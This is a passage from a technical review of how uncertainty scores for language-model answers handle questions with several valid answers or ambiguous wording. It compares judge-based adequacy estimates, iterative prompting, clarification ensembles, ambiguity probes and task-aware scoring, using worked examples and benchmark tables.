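| C | 9 salmon, 1 camel | 0.33 | 0.1 |

A and B have the same semantic entropy, −(2 · 0.3 · ln 0.3 + 2 · 0.2 · ln 0.2), or 1.37 nats, although A is always right and B is usually wrong. C has the lowest entropy and the most errors. The last column, Ilia and Aziz's adequacy estimate, puts the models in the right order. It is the share of sampled replies that a judge accepts without seeing any reference answers.

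They tested the adequacy estimate on OPT, a family of models from 2022, with ten samples per prompt. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, answering the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, and predicting the next word of a text. The estimate had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in every setting except for one model on AmbigQA and a tie on the passage questions. Five samples worked about as well as ten.

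For 50 of the passage questions, people grouped the replies by meaning, which removed any grouping errors from semantic entropy. The adequacy estimate still did better, even with an automatic judge. So semantic entropy's weakness here is that it treats different meanings as a sign of error. The AmbigQA results provide less evidence about this, because OPT's replies to those questions differed mostly in wording.

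The estimate also did better on clear questions, probably because a judge can reject an error that the model repeats, as with C's salmon. Rejecting such errors is useful in practice but makes the comparison harder to interpret. The judge for the passage questions was Mistral-Nemo, a 2024 model that may be better at the task than OPT because it is newer. Ilia and Aziz did not check the judge by hand on AmbigQA, where it had to rely on its own knowledge.

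Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, the expected estimates for the three models are 0.90, 0.34 and 0.18, so their order stays the same. A misconception that the judge shares with a model does much more harm, since a judge that also classifies salmon as desert animals would give C a perfect score. Some cases have no clear verdict. Much of Antarctica is technically a desert, so two careful judges could disagree about a penguin.

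The estimate also applies to the question as a whole, so B's reply gets 0.3 whether it is "camel" or "squid". A system that already has a judge could use the judge's verdict on the reply itself. Ilia and Aziz take a first step towards this by choosing one of the accepted replies as the model's answer.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no judge. The model answers the question, then answers it again with its first answer in the prompt. The first answer should influence the second if the model is guessing, but not if it has learned several right answers. The small model trained on invented questions in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* behaved this way.

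After many rounds, the score compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two answers were independent:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · ln(P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))), summed over the pairs of a first answer a and a second answer b

Suppose a model names Paris or Lyon as the capital of France with equal probability, and always repeats its first answer when a second prompt includes it. The mutual information between the two answers is 0.69 nats. If a model names a camel or a fennec fox with equal probability and ignores its earlier answer, all four pairs of answers are equally likely and the mutual information is zero. Semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, so here it is the second prompt that separates ignorance from valid variety.

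In practice, the iterative prompting score has predicted errors very poorly. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a small network to predict errors from each of six scores. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, iterative prompting had a PRR of 0.01, compared with 0.42 for semantic entropy. They note that the poor result agrees with the near-chance results of Tomov and colleagues on questions with several valid answers.

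One likely reason is that a model may take the earlier answer as a hint about what the user wants. With an ambiguous question such as "Who won the World Cup?", the earlier answer may suggest which tournament the user means, so the second answer depends on the first even in a model that knows every winner. Another likely reason is that a model may avoid repeating itself, for example by naming a different animal after "camel". If it always switches between camel and fox, the mutual information is again 0.69 nats, though every reply is right. A third is that a model that repeats one wrong answer whatever the prompt contains gets a score of zero.

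The score was also weak on TriviaQA, where most questions have one answer. Its PRR there was 0.20, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. Valid variety therefore can't fully explain the weak results, and the score seems to lose much of the signal that ordinarily separates correct answers from errors.

### Rewriting the question

Ambiguity can also be removed before the model answers. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications of a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", each clarification might name a different country. The model under test answers every clarified version several times, and the entropy of all the answers together splits into two parts:

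H(answers) = MI(answers; clarification) + average H(answers within one clarification)

The first part is the disagreement between clarifications, which Hou and colleagues attribute to ambiguity. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. They treat it as epistemic because they assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

When GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the first part detected ambiguous questions in AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 0.90 with the dataset's own clarifications, but these come from the same annotations that define which questions are ambiguous. Good clarifications are hard to write for AmbigQA because some ambiguities become apparent only after reading Wikipedia.

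Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep this split but replace groups with degrees of similarity:

1. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications of the question.
2. The model under test answers each of them ten times.
3. An embedding model converts the answers into vectors, and a program computes an entropy from their similarities, much as in Kernel Language Entropy. It does this once for all the answers and once for each clarification.
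4. The average entropy within a clarification is the epistemic part. The rest of the total is the part due to ambiguity.

For example, the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" can refer to a team or a player. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the team reading and "Yogi Berra" to the player reading, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is zero and all the spread in its answers comes from ambiguity.

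The table gives AUROC values from their tests, with Phi-4 before the slash and Llama 4 Maverick after it. AmbigInst is a synthetic set of ambiguous instructions.

| Target | Semantic entropy | Clarification ensemble | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.85 |
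| Errors, Natural Questions | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.75 |

The last two rows use total uncertainty, which still includes ambiguity, and so did Hou and colleagues when they tested their method on errors. Neither set of results therefore shows whether separating out ambiguity helps to predict errors. If the split works as intended, the epistemic part alone should predict errors better than the total on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions.

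The two clarification methods may have outperformed semantic entropy because of two advantages that would help even on unambiguous questions. They could use up to 100 answers per question, while semantic entropy used ten. They also varied the question, which tests whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes and can expose errors that repeated sampling misses.

The approach would fail on "Name a desert animal." The question is already clear, so a good clarifier would leave it unchanged or only rephrase it. Model A would name the same four animals under every version, so the disagreement between versions would be zero and the method would count all 1.37 nats as epistemic, although A is never wrong. This gap is serious because Yang and colleagues found that entropy lost more of its predictive value on clear questions with several answers than on ambiguous ones.

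A clarifier could instead add a condition that fits only one answer, such as "Name a desert animal with a hump", which would move the spread to the first part. But a clarifier that can add conditions could also hide errors. For model B, it might write "Name an animal that swims upriver to breed", and salmon would look like the answer to another valid reading of the question.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, rule this out by requiring a valid clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be right for the original question. They group clarifications with the same answer into one class. They prove that, if every valid answer has at least one valid clarification, valid answers and classes match one to one. Finding all the valid clarifications is therefore the same problem as finding all the valid answers.

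The CircleClar method looks for the valid answers that a particular model can give. The model lists every answer it rates as plausible, writes a clarification of the question for each, and then answers each clarified question several times. An answer stays on the list only if the model gives it again often enough. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films can give only one valid answer, even though the question is ambiguous.

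CircleClar recovered these sets of answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. In Tang and colleagues' test of whether a model could give more than one valid answer, most earlier ambiguity scores performed close to chance. The check on each answer mainly removes invented answers, but it can't remove an error that the model makes consistently, because the model will return to that answer too.

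Tang and colleagues then use the size of the set to choose a response. The model abstains if the set is empty, answers if the set has one member and asks for clarification if it has more. This rule is sensible for the question about the snake, but for "Name a desert animal" it would make the model ask which animal the user had in mind, when any of them would do.

### Predicting whether a question is ambiguous

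Instead of rewriting questions, Staliūnaitė and colleagues predict which ones are ambiguous and treat their scores differently. They try two corrections. One trains two error predictors, one on clear questions and one on ambiguous ones, and combines them according to the probability â that the question is ambiguous:

prediction = (1 − â) · prediction for clear questions + â · prediction for ambiguous questions

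The other correction uses a single predictor and adds a multiple of â to its score. Either correction can also use the dataset's ambiguity labels, in which case â is 0 or 1.

Ordinary uncertainty scores detect ambiguity poorly. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, all six scores tested had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. Simple classifiers trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.71 to 0.73, so the hidden states contain some information about ambiguity that is not reflected in the spread of the model's answers.

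The next table gives the PRR for Qwen3-14B with no correction and with the two combined predictors, first with the dataset's labels and then with predicted ambiguity.

| Score | AmbigQA: none | Dataset labels | Predicted | TriviaQA: none | Dataset labels | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
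| Iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores together | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

On AmbigQA, where people labelled the ambiguity, using the labels raises the PRR of every score. The gain is 0.05 for semantic entropy but only 0.02 for a predictor that uses all six scores, so combining scores already provides most of the benefit of correcting for ambiguity.

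For semantic entropy, predicted ambiguity brings larger gains than the ambiguity labels do, which is odd because a prediction of a label should not be more useful than the label itself. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes or no. That may be part of the explanation, but for iterative prompting on TriviaQA, the labels leave the PRR at about 0.20, while the predictions raise it to 0.57. The ambiguity predictor has probably also learned something about errors directly, such as how hard a question is, so not all of its gains come from separating ambiguity from error.

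The labels for TriviaQA are doubtful too. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions at about 16%, but the Qwen model they used to label the dataset seems to have marked far more as ambiguous. Qwen3-14B answered 71.9% of all the questions correctly, 75.9% of those labelled clear and 67.5% of those labelled ambiguous. These figures imply that about 48% of the questions were labelled ambiguous. If the true share is 16%, at least two thirds of those labels are wrong, which could explain why they helped so little. Even a 16% share would matter for other research, because TriviaQA is the usual benchmark for questions with one right answer.

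A third dataset, of yes-or-no questions, shows a much larger gain. Knowing the labels raises the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.09 to 0.97. This gain is almost an artefact, because knowing which questions are ambiguous nearly reveals which answers are right. Where the evidence conflicts, the dataset accepts both "yes" and "no", so no model can get an ambiguous question wrong. The test set has only about 18 clear questions, and Qwen3-14B made all eight of its errors on them.

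In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) detected ambiguity far better, working with medical questions. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. Across four models and three datasets, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. In one example, a user asked how to treat an itchy red rash, and the probe scored the question 0.82. When the user added that the rash had appeared after they tried a new lotion, the score fell to 0.39.

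Ambiguous and clear questions are probably easier to tell apart in this dataset than in real use, because GPT-4o made the ambiguous versions by rewriting clear exam questions, leaving out details or replacing them with vague terms. The probe may therefore respond partly to length and style. Its AUROC of about 0.72 on AmbigQA, whose questions come from real searches, may be a better guide to ordinary use.

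Liu and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to ask the user for more detail, and accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on average. They simulated the user's reply by substituting the original, clear question. But this test contained only ambiguous questions, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done about as well. The result is evidence that clarification helps, but only weak evidence that the probe can identify which questions need it. The probe also doesn't help with clear questions that have several valid answers, such as "Name a desert animal".

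### Scoring the form of the answer

In two of its five tasks, *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) focuses mainly on clear questions with several answers. Its method is based on the premise that a user usually wants a certain kind of answer, such as a single name, a list or a set of probabilities. The method converts every sampled reply into that form, chooses a measure of distance between two answers, and finds the answer with the smallest average distance to the samples. That average distance is the uncertainty score.

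For a single name, with a distance of 0 for the same name and 1 for a different one, the best answer is the most common one and the score is one minus its share. This is ordinary consistency. For lists, the distance is the number of items that appear in one list but not in the other. The best list then contains every item found in at least half of the samples, and the score is

Σ min(share of lists with the item, share without it), summed over the items

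Suppose a model is asked ten times which oceans border the United States, and it lists the Pacific all ten times, the Atlantic six times and the Indian Ocean once. The best list is the Pacific and the Atlantic, even if the model never wrote exactly that list, and the score is 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the model names a different ocean every time, no ocean appears in half the lists, so the best answer is an empty list, which amounts to abstaining.

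Across four models with 20 samples each, this score had the best average rank for predicting answer quality in four of the five tasks. On the fifth, TriviaQA, it was competitive with existing scores. The best answers were also better than those from ordinary decoding. On MAQA, the lists from Gemma 3 12B had an average of 0.60 wrong or missing items, compared with 0.67 for beam search, a standard method for finding likely text.

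The score is also a lower bound on the average distance between the model's samples and the right answer. A high score therefore means that the model makes frequent or large mistakes, but a low score, like low entropy, does not rule them out.

Converting replies to lists does not help when each reply names one item. Model A's four desert animals have shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, so none reaches 0.5. The best list is therefore empty and the score is 1.0. Model B gets the same result. Converting to lists works only if the prompt asks for all the answers, as in the original MAQA tests.

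The version with probabilities comes closer to solving the problem. The model outputs a probability estimate for each answer several times. The score is the same mutual information used for ensembles, but computed across one model's repeated estimates instead of across several models, so it is high only when the estimates differ.

The score is zero if a model rates camel and fennec fox as equally good answers every time, but 0.69 if it rates camel as certain half the time and fennec fox as certain the other half. A model's output can therefore show that several answers are valid without raising its uncertainty score.

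The score depends on the model stating its beliefs well. On MAQA*, the average of the stated distributions was closer to the reference than any other method's answer, but the divergence was still between 5.0 and 10.4 for the four models. Divergences that large probably mean the models often gave almost no probability to valid answers. The target was again the whole distribution, so the result does not show how well the score would predict whether one named animal lives in a desert.
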